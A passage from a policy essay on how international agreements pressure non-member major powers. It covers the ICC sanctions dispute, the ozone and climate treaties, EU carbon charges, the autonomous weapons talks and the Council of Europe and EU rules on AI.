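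The evidence on non-parties themselves is thinner. Hillebrecht (2016), in *The Deterrent Effects of the International Criminal Court*, found that the Court's involvement in Libya in 2011 was associated with less violence against civilians. But NATO was bombing Libyan government forces during much of the same period, so the Court's effect is hard to isolate even with statistical controls. Libya was also a weak state facing a united Security Council.

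The court's clearest effect on leaders of stronger states is to limit their travel. Putin took part by video in a 2023 summit in South Africa, which is a member of the court and had a duty to arrest him, but the war in Ukraine continued.

### Missed arrests and departures

The Court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country in 2015. Mongolia welcomed Putin in 2024. In 2025 Italy sent home a Libyan suspect it had already arrested, and Hungary hosted Netanyahu. The Court's judges found that each government had broken its obligations, but the members did not punish any of them. A government that arrests a powerful visitor faces the anger of the visitor's country alone, while all the members share the benefit of the arrest, so the many refusals are unsurprising.

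Hungary's government announced during Netanyahu's visit that it would leave the Court, and it gave formal notice in June 2025. In September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger called the Court a tool of neocolonial repression and said they were leaving immediately, although the Rome Statute requires a year's notice to the UN. None of the four seems to have completed its departure. The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) counted 125 members in December 2026, the same number as before the announcements, and described the whole European Union as backing the Court.

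Only Burundi and the Philippines have left, in 2017 and 2019, both after the Court began to examine crimes by their own governments. The Court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member, so leaving did not protect the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. So far, governments seem to have turned against the Court because of its cases against them or their allies. American pressure may change that, but there is no clear example yet.

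### Sharing the cost

Eight American allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, publicly objected to the October sanctions, but resisting them is harder. The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to obey listed foreign sanctions and lets them claim damages for the harm those sanctions cause. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the European Commission to apply the statute before the licence expires. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option," and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

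Their caution has some basis. The EU extended the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. Duval thinks the Court is an easier case, since a firm that supplies its electricity or catering has far less business in the United States to lose. That seems right for caterers but is less convincing for banks, which the Court needs in order to pay its suppliers. The Dutch government has been looking for a way to keep the Court's payments going, which its foreign minister called "challenging" in The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

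The delay is already affecting the Court's supporters. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warned that campaign groups risk American retaliation for giving the Court evidence or representing victims. Banks, suppliers and charities that withdraw protect themselves but make the Court harder to run. Member governments can prevent this only by taking on the risk themselves, for example by guaranteeing a payment channel or compensating firms that lose American business.

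On 7 December the members unanimously set up a contact group of up to 11 states to seek an end to the sanctions. They did not adopt the American demands, and the group cannot make decisions for them. But Van den Berg reports that several diplomats were privately open to clarifying whether the Court can prosecute sitting leaders of countries that have not joined it. Exempting those leaders would not protect their soldiers, so it would meet only part of the American objection.

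Opponents of the weapons bans mostly lobbied against them and refused to join, but the Court, which can imprison citizens of countries that never joined, faces an attempt to destroy it. An AI agreement that let members fine American developers or shut them out of their markets would also invite retaliation, and the United States has already retaliated or applied pressure over European rules on aviation emissions and AI. The agreement's members would need to decide in advance who would compensate the first company or country the United States punished, a question the Court's members still have not settled despite more than twenty years' warning.

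## Trade penalties against non-parties: the ozone and climate agreements

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases also put pressure on countries that had not accepted it, but it provoked nothing like the American campaign against the Court. Its members agreed to stop trading with outsiders in the chemicals they were phasing out, and every country eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalty, and the United States never joined it. The contrast suggests that trade penalties can help, but it may overstate their effect on a reluctant major power, because the United States supported the ozone treaty. The European Union tried to charge American and Chinese airlines for their emissions in 2012 and backed down within a year.

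### What members could not trade

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The original text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Within three years, members had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and any member that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of those products from non-parties. Members also had five years to decide whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

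The rules on exports were less direct. From 1993, developing countries that belonged to the treaty could not sell the chemicals to outsiders. Richer members could, but each ton they sold to outsiders used up a ton of their own shrinking consumption allowance. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from that year, according to the text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Members also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to outsiders, and could not offer new subsidies, aid or loans for equipment that would help outsiders make the chemicals.

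A country that did not want to be bound by the treaty could still avoid the import bans by making the required cuts. Members could keep buying from it if they found that it had fully complied with the treaty's limits and it had sent them the data to prove it.

### Why the threat was enough

Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined the treaty, because outsiders that made CFCs lost customers and those that imported them lost suppliers. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point, after which the remaining market was so small that countries had little choice but to join. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the OECD.

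Members of the ozone treaty hardly had to punish anyone. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that they never imposed the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Such threats often fail because a trade penalty also hurts the country that imposes it, which makes harsher threats harder to believe. But members of the ozone treaty had a reason to carry out theirs, because banning trade with outsiders would have prevented what economists call leakage. If only members had cut production, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone some of the benefit.

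The parties to the Montreal Protocol abandoned one part of its trade restrictions, a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts had judged the ban impracticable because a customs officer cannot tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. The trade restrictions that campaigners have proposed for AI could face the same problem with goods designed using a forbidden model.

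Money helped too. Developing countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones but had more time, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. Rich members had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. India, which had been planning to expand its CFC industry, at first resisted the treaty and joined in 1992, after members had agreed to set up the fund. It is hard to say how much the trade rules influenced that decision. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules' main purpose had been to widen membership or to prevent leakage.

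### The United States was on the inside

Under Article 16, the ozone treaty could take effect only once at least 11 states had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. This threshold gave the largest consumers something close to a veto, which the drafters of the landmine ban deliberately avoided. It also meant that the trade penalties would hurt non-members from the first day, because members would already make up most of the market.

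The largest consumers of CFCs were willing to limit them. The United States pressed for a treaty, and DuPont, an American company and the world's biggest CFC manufacturer, backed international limits in 1986. Barrett points out that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Protecting the ozone layer was also fairly cheap compared with the skin cancer it would prevent.

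Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, but this applies more to the United States than to countries like India, which were planning to produce more. The trade rules probably did persuade some of those countries to join, but access to the American market was part of what they stood to lose. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have to use access to smaller markets to influence countries with larger ones.

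### Kyoto had no penalty for staying out

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich and former communist countries for 2008–12 and set no limits for developing countries. American diplomats helped design it, but the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The treaty would take effect once 55 states had joined, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect without the United States in 2005, but needed Russia to reach the emissions threshold.

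Most countries joined the Kyoto Protocol because it required little of them. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions had since fallen by almost 29 percent, so it had spare allowances to sell. After the United States pulled out, Canada and Japan said they would ratify only if they received more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed.

By 2005, emissions in the United States, which had refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, were 16 percent above their 1990 level. Canada had joined and promised to cut its emissions by 6 percent, but they had risen by 25 percent. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions rose 32 percent between 1988 and 2004. These figures predate the protocol's limits, which applied from 2008 to 2012. The members as a group met their targets for that period, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry and a recession, though Canada withdrew in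 2012.

The treaty's main penalty for members was also weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But the next period's limits needed that country's consent, so it could insist on generous ones or leave the treaty. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida's citrus fruit. George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before an election. A trade threat can therefore change even the United States' policy, although in that case it had already accepted the rules that allowed Europe to retaliate.

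Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, urged negotiators to consider having the next climate treaty restrict trade with non-parties, as treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste already did. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no such rule.

### When joining pays

A small calculation shows where a tipping point comes from. Suppose members put a tariff on everything they import from an outsider, and the outsider's government cares only about national income. It joins if:

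**penalty rate × exports as a share of GDP × members' share of those exports > cost of complying as a share of GDP**

A country whose exports are worth 20 percent of GDP and go only to members would lose 2 percent of GDP to a 10 percent penalty by staying out. If complying costs 1 percent of GDP, it joins once members take more than half its exports. Every country that joins increases the share of exports that the remaining non-members sell to members, so one decision to join can lead to others.

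Trade penalties are less likely to persuade large economies that trade relatively little. American exports are a little over a tenth of GDP. With the same penalty and the same cost of complying, members would have to buy about nine-tenths of those exports for the United States to gain by joining.

Even this probably overstates the pressure. The formula treats the whole tariff as a loss to the exporting country, but foreign customers would pay part of it and exporters could sell some goods elsewhere. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) estimates that a 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods would reduce China's national income by 0.018 percent, while the formula would give about 0.05 percent. The formula also leaves out retaliation, domestic politics and any benefit the country gets from the treaty itself.

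Another simplification is to treat compliance as the only cost of joining. A new member must also restrict its trade with countries still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present a later model by Barrett that includes this lost trade. In an example with 11 identical countries, each loses 1 unit of income for every country it cannot trade with, and complying costs 3 units after subtracting the benefits. If six of the other ten have joined, a country loses 6 units by staying out. If it joins, it loses 4 units from trade with the remaining outsiders and 3 from complying, or 7 in all, so it stays out. Once seven have joined, staying out costs 7 units and joining costs 6, so later countries gain by joining, but the first seven need some other reason to join.

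### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built a much fuller version of this calculation. In his model, club members charge at least an agreed price for emitting carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the EU, and assumes that each acts to raise its own income. It starts with a set of members and lets random groups of regions join or leave whenever the group would benefit, until no group would gain by switching. He tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

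In the model, no region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When it started with the countries that had emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, their agreement still collapsed every time without a tariff. Small tariffs greatly increased participation as long as the carbon price was modest.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result in Nordhaus's model |
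|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins with a tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins with a tariff of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff |

At $100 a ton, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, because the cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price and the cost of the tariff does not. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Across all versions with a tariff, the EU joined 83 percent of the time, the United States 70 percent, China 63 percent and India 53 percent.

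Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining the club at a carbon price of $25, with the other rich countries already in it. With no tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion by joining. But it would make $36.7 billion a year from its own tariffs on the countries still outside, more than twice the $15.6 billion it would lose to the club's tariffs if it stayed out. Much of the incentive to join therefore comes from taxing non-members, and that income would disappear if every country joined.

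The model's most doubtful assumption is that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but some of the countries the tariffs target would have to agree. The model also does little to explain how a club would begin. A small club would have less market power, and its members would pay for expensive emissions cuts while cheaper ones went unmade elsewhere. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what another country should do, and warns that harsh penalties in support of an unfair agreement could start a trade war. Nordhaus also writes that the club's benefits would have to justify the danger to the trading system, and he presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal.

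### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

The EU had already learned how major powers might respond when it regulated emissions from international flights. Kyoto had left these emissions to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, which made little progress in ten years. In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation in its emissions trading system, which requires companies to hold a permit for each ton they emit. From 2012, any airline flying into or out of the EU would need permits for the whole flight, including the part outside European airspace. Although this was EU law, not a treaty, it resembled a trade measure against non-parties because foreign airlines had to accept it to use European airports.

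The scheme would cost little. Airlines would get most permits free at first, and *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* (Vihma and van Asselt, 2014) put the cost at one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight. The EU also offered to exempt countries with comparable measures and to withdraw the scheme if ICAO agreed on a global one. The EU's highest court rejected a challenge by American airlines.

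Other governments still objected. On 6 February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission or to raise fares to cover the cost, according to Clifford Chance's *Turbulence in the EU ETS* (2012). More than two dozen countries, including India, Russia and the United States, opposed the scheme (Cozens, *China bans airlines from paying EU carbon charges*, 2012). Later that month many of them met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures, including charges on European airlines and limits on their routes. India told its airlines not to comply, and Russia refused new flight permits to Finnair.

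China's most effective target was Airbus, a company inside the EU that went on to lobby against the EU's own law. Airbus said that China was blocking orders worth at least $12 billion, including 35 long-haul jets, Skift reported. Its chief executive, Tom Enders, warned that 2,000 jobs were at risk, and he and eight other aviation executives wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to ask for a compromise, according to Arab News.

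On 12 November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for a year on applying its emissions trading scheme to flights to and from the EU, while keeping the rules for flights within it, according to Centre for Aviation's *EU calls one-year freeze on EU ETS for aviation* (2012). The next day the US Congress gave final approval to a bill against the scheme, which Barack Obama signed two weeks later. U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) told the transportation secretary to ban participation in the scheme if he found a ban to be in the public interest.

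The Commission said it had acted because talks at ICAO were going well. Vihma and van Asselt think it wanted to act before the American bill passed, and that France and Germany were worried about Airbus. The campaign group Transport & Environment cites a letter in which Airbus told China's aviation authority that it had helped persuade the EU. China Eastern Airlines ordered 60 Airbus planes two weeks after the announcement. Aircraft orders depend on many things, but the timing was probably not a coincidence. The one-year pause became lasting, and the scheme's coverage fell from 210 million tons of emissions to 84 million.

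The dispute may have helped the EU get a global agreement. When the Senate passed the American bill, Annie Petsonk of the Environmental Defense Fund said the European scheme was the only thing that had moved ICAO to serious talks after 15 years of inaction. In 2016 ICAO adopted a global scheme, in which airlines offset some of their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. If Petsonk was right, the EU's threat produced a weaker agreement that the major powers could accept.

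In July 2026 the Commission tried again but avoided those powers. From 2029, its plan would cover departing flights to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. According to Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, that includes Istanbul and Dubai but not the United States or China. India is also outside the circle. Fear of retaliation may not be the only reason for the boundary. Knauth (2026), in *EU will Emissionshandel für Flüge auch außerhalb Europas*, notes that the circle includes the hubs of Turkish Airlines, Emirates and Qatar Airways, which have taken passengers from European airlines. Lufthansa praised the Commission for addressing the imbalance. ICAO objected that the plan would undermine its own scheme. By December, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt had also opposed the plan, according to Corry (2026), in *Middle Eastern states oppose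 EU aviation emissions plan*.

### The carbon border charge

The EU has been firmer with its charge on imported goods, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It applies the EU's carbon price to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025). At first, importers only had to report emissions, and the charge itself took effect on 1 January 2026. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it unilaterally, and the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025.

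Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to make countries join a climate agreement, because they affect only the carbon in traded goods, and most of a country's emissions come from things it never exports. But the European charge does reward governments for pricing carbon at home. Article 9 of the EU's regulation lets importers deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. The ozone treaty similarly spared outsiders that complied with its limits.

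India seems to be responding to the EU's carbon border charge. Its government has been asking the EU and Britain to recognise its Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, according to Prokerala's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026). Webindia123's *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation* (2026) reported that India and the EU agreed in October 2026 to cooperate more closely on carbon pricing and on monitoring emissions. India adopted its scheme in 2023, the year the EU adopted the charge, but it also had its own reasons for doing so. The charge has probably affected the design of the scheme more than India's decision to have one.

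India has so far mostly bargained, whereas China retaliated. The EU is one of India's largest trading partners, and the two sides have used their trade deal to discuss the charge. India's approach could change as the costs grow. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes small steel exporters facing new paperwork and weaker European demand. *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (Euronews, 2026) reports growing opposition around the world.

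Much may depend on whether the EU accepts India's scheme as a carbon price. Shukla and Shandilya argue in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* (2026) that it may not qualify, because it awards tradable credits to companies that cut their emissions below a benchmark. Britain will start its own border charge in 2027. It has already recognised the scheme, according to Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* (2026), but Indian exporters will still have to prove what they paid.

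## Two AI negotiations that kept the major powers in

Two negotiations on AI have tried to avoid a fight like the one over aviation emissions by settling for what the major powers would accept. Talks on autonomous weapons have included the United States, Russia and China since 2014 but have not yet produced a treaty. The Council of Europe produced a treaty on AI and human rights, which the United States signed after negotiators had weakened it to meet American objections.

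### Who blocked the autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, like a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software identifies as an enemy vehicle. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions abandoned. Most of these governments came to favour a "two-tier" approach (Just Security, 2023), in which a treaty would ban weapons that no human meaningfully controls and regulate the rest. Campaigners and the Red Cross also want to ban any autonomous weapons that target people.

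Among the opponents, the United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea preferred voluntary measures, while Russia opposed new rules of any kind. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed a binding protocol (an added treaty on a particular weapon) at the convention's 2021 review conference. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures."

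Russia also obstructed the meetings themselves. In March 2022 it refused to adopt the agenda, saying sanctions had stopped its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute used up two of the five days and left only informal sessions for the other three. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from commenting on a draft report, but the United States and other governments defended the groups.

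Russia, India and the United States also argued on the merits that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine cannot panic. That may prove true of some weapons, but it is a better argument against a total ban than against the two-tier approach, which would allow autonomous functions under human control.

The talks made some progress. In November 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a good enough basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had done so a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal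 autonomous weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

### Large majorities for mild resolutions

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria has introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons there each year since 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names the states that opposed the 2023 resolution, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names those that opposed the 2025 one.

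| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In 2026 the resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

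The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third, while China abstained on all three. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained in 2024. Most of these countries were worried about a land war with Russia, and four of them left the landmine ban the following year. By 2025 Poland was the only one of the six still abstaining.

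The majorities make support for a treaty look stronger than it is, because the resolutions asked for little. The first requested a report from the UN secretary-general. The second arranged informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third arranged no more talks and urged the Geneva forum to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations." In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish for a treaty.

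The Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Austria and its co-sponsors chose to support the Geneva talks rather than replace them. They seem to have been cautious even in a forum where opponents could not block them.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's next review conference, in November 2026, was the obvious moment to start negotiating. In October, 50 states asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The United States proposed taking five years. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous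 weapons* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority still supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had proposed weaker alternatives to all of its main terms. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a protocol but told states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft had dropped the prohibitions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate."

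Under the final decision, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Any one state can therefore block the text or, if the group agrees on one, stop it from becoming a protocol.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian distinguished between the two, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). They accused Russia of filibustering but thought the United States, which did not want a treaty either, was looking for wording that everyone could accept. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. The Guardian also listed France and Germany among the countries resisting a binding law, although it had counted both among the 50 states asking for negotiations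 in October. They may have wanted to negotiate without committing to a binding result.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward." It goes further than earlier decisions, as the forum's task moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. But that change in wording took five years, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations under way by the end of 2026. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

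### Whether to leave

Since 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have wanted governments to leave the forum. They argue that a successful treaty process needs a shared goal, a deadline, the power to vote and room for outside groups, and that the Geneva talks have not reliably had any of these. Bonnie Docherty, who works for both organisations, uses the cluster munitions talks as her model. Governments had to accept the aim of a ban before they could take part. They could also outvote a minority. They never needed to, but Docherty thinks the possibility was enough to prevent veto threats. In November she told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

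The November result may even help the campaign if, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in World Politics Review, failed talks rally a treaty's supporters.

Delay could also do more harm with autonomous weapons than it did with mines. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn points out that soldiers can map a minefield and clear it. Automated targeting spreads through software, military doctrine and purchasing, and would be much harder to remove once armies depend on it.

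The main argument for staying in the current forum is that a treaty without the countries that make these weapons would not cover the weapons that matter. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China might lose interest in a protocol if the talks moved. A separate treaty could also split the law, with its members following one set of rules while the major military powers insisted that the existing laws of war were enough. Allies fighting together might then disagree about whether they could use the same drone.

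The forum succeeded in banning blinding lasers before armies used them widely or relied on them. Nunn thinks this worked because the rule was early, narrow and technically clear. But armies already find autonomy useful, partly because a drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

Supporters of staying tend to overlook that Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and then never join it. Staying keeps the makers in the negotiations but doesn't guarantee that they will become members. It improves the chance that some of them will accept the result, as the United States did with the weaker rules on landmines.

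Supporters who left Geneva could take the rolling text with them, so the work done there would not be wasted. How many countries would follow them is much less certain. A ban joined mainly by states with no plans to build autonomous weapons would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, but one that included France, Germany and Ukraine would constrain countries that have a real use for the weapons. Supporters could use the next two years to find out whether such countries would join, and be ready to leave if Russia blocks the text in 2028.

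### Why the landmine campaigners moved sooner

Autonomous weapons have been through more than twelve years of talks in a forum that the landmine campaigners left after one failed attempt.

Part of the reason is probably that landmines were easier to campaign against. They were familiar and had injured many thousands of people, and agreeing on a definition didn't take years. Many of the governments that led the campaign could also do without mines. Several governments that might lead this campaign are investing in military AI and don't yet know how much they will want to use it.

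Landmine campaigners also had the support of Canada, which was willing to lead separate treaty talks. Austria has been the most active sponsor of UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, but those resolutions have sent the subject back to the talks in Geneva.

The talks on autonomous weapons have also never failed outright. They have kept ending with another mandate, usually a little better than the last, so a cautious government could always find a reason to continue with them. The 1996 review of the landmine rules, by contrast, ended with a finished agreement that plainly was not a ban, so supporters of a ban had no reason to keep waiting for that process to produce one.

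### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence between 2022 and 2024, together with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China took no part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022, so the United States was the only major power that negotiators could hope to keep.

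The convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people build or use AI systems. Governments must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States wanted the treaty's duties to apply to public bodies, with each government free to decide whether to extend them to companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. The compromise, Article 3, gave the United States most of what it wanted. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government need only "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures," and it must declare which it has chosen.

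A leading developer that builds a model for the general market falls into this looser category. Its government could argue that existing consumer law, or perhaps even a voluntary code, is an appropriate measure.

The national security exemption is just as broad. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, nor does it cover research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. These exemptions mean that the convention could do little about catastrophic risks from frontier AI even if members wanted it to, though it was never mainly about those risks.

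### What the concessions bought

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened, alongside the EU, Britain, Israel and six smaller European countries. Canada and Japan signed the following February. Nobody ratified the convention in its first year. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, so it can take effect without US ratification.

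Joe Biden's administration signed but had not ratified when it left office four months later. Donald Trump's administration has shown little interest in binding international rules on AI. In 2025 it voted against the autonomous weapons resolution and a milder one on military AI. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in opposing the milder resolution, according to the United Nations. The administration then chose a voluntary accord for its own developers. American ratification therefore looks very unlikely.

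The concessions secured a signature from the United States, which obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That obligation means little because the treaty lets a government treat its AI companies more or less as it likes. American diplomats had also shaped the Kyoto Protocol, with no more effect.

The negotiators could have written a stricter convention that also covered private companies. The EU's 27 members could hardly have objected, because the EU was finishing its AI Act during the same months, and that law puts binding duties on companies, including developers of general-purpose models. But the United States would not have joined, and Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel might not have either.

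It would also have changed less than its supporters hoped. EU countries had already accepted stricter rules at home, so the main effect would have been on the 19 Council members outside the EU, of which only Britain has a large AI industry. The negotiators gave up fairly little and kept several middle powers involved, including Japan, which makes equipment and materials essential to advanced chip production. The compromise may still be worthwhile for those countries if they ratify the treaty and choose to apply its duties to companies.

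The bargain with the United States was poor, mainly because the negotiators granted the exemptions before the country had joined. Every member can use them whether or not the United States ever joins. With landmines, the United States did at least ratify the weaker rules. Negotiators who expect to weaken an AI treaty for a major power could make the concession lapse if that power has not ratified within a few years.

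## The European Union's AI code and the companies that did not sign

The European Union has been stricter with AI companies than the Council of Europe's negotiators were. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts binding duties on any company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The EU did not need the US or Chinese government's consent, because it can require companies to follow its rules if they want to do business there, as ports did with oil tankers.

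A voluntary code of practice accompanies the EU's AI Act. Most leading American developers have signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only part of it.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

"General-purpose" models can do many tasks, and the Act regulates them separately from the products that companies build with them. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI.

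These stricter duties apply to models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that a developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

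The Act does not specify how a company should assess and reduce these risks. The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out how it will measure risks and which it will accept. For each model, it looks for possible dangers, tests for them, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also protect the model from theft and report its findings and any serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

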